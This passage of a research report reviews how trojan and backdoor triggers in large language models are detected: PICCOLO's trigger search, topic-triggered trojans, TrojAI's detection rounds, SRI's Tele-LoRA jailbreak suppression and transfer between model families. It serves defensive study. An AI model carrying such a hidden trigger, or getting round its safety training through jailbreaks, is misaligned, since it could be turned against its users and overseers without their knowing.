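Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images, whatever the size of the model, because words cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers and 125 trillion three-token triggers. The detector PICCOLO instead represents each unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually until one word dominates.

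That approach assumes the trigger consists of particular words, but researchers have also made trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the prompt is worded. A language model's harmful output can also take many forms, so there may be no short list of target labels to check. For such models, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

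This verdict is stronger than the programme's own experiments support. The two detection rounds with large language models together included only 171 models, none with more than about 9 billion parameters, and detection in the first round was perfect. The failure in October 2024 is good evidence that success on one set of language models does not guarantee success on the next, but weaker evidence that detection is infeasible in general.

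### From one family of language models to another

TrojAI has published no results for large language models in which a detector was trained on one model family and tested on another. The closest experiment tested a repair method, SRI's Tele-LoRA. This small network takes a language model's activations on harmless sentences as input and generates a LoRA adapter meant to suppress unwanted behaviour. SRI trained it to make Llama 3.1 8B resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Without further training, it also reduced jailbreaks in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which have different numbers of layers and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B.

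Tele-LoRA works across model families because its structure, like that of SRI's weight-based detectors, does not depend on the number or order of neurons. The result suggests that at least some information about unwanted behaviour can carry over between model families. But suppressing jailbreaks is a different task from deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and a repair can help even if it is applied to clean models.

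Of the 2026 detectors, Khilar's method for finding trigger words comes closest to working across model families, but it needs clean models from each new family. Lelle's weight statistic worked on small Qwen adapters but did little better than guessing on Llama. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each family.

These experiments cover small models or adapters, and none trains a single detector on several families and tests it on another. Such a test would be the language-model equivalent of the ArcGen benchmark, and would take a lot of compute with full models but fairly little with adapters. The 500 labelled adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each family would be enough to start, provided the detector could compare adapters of different sizes.
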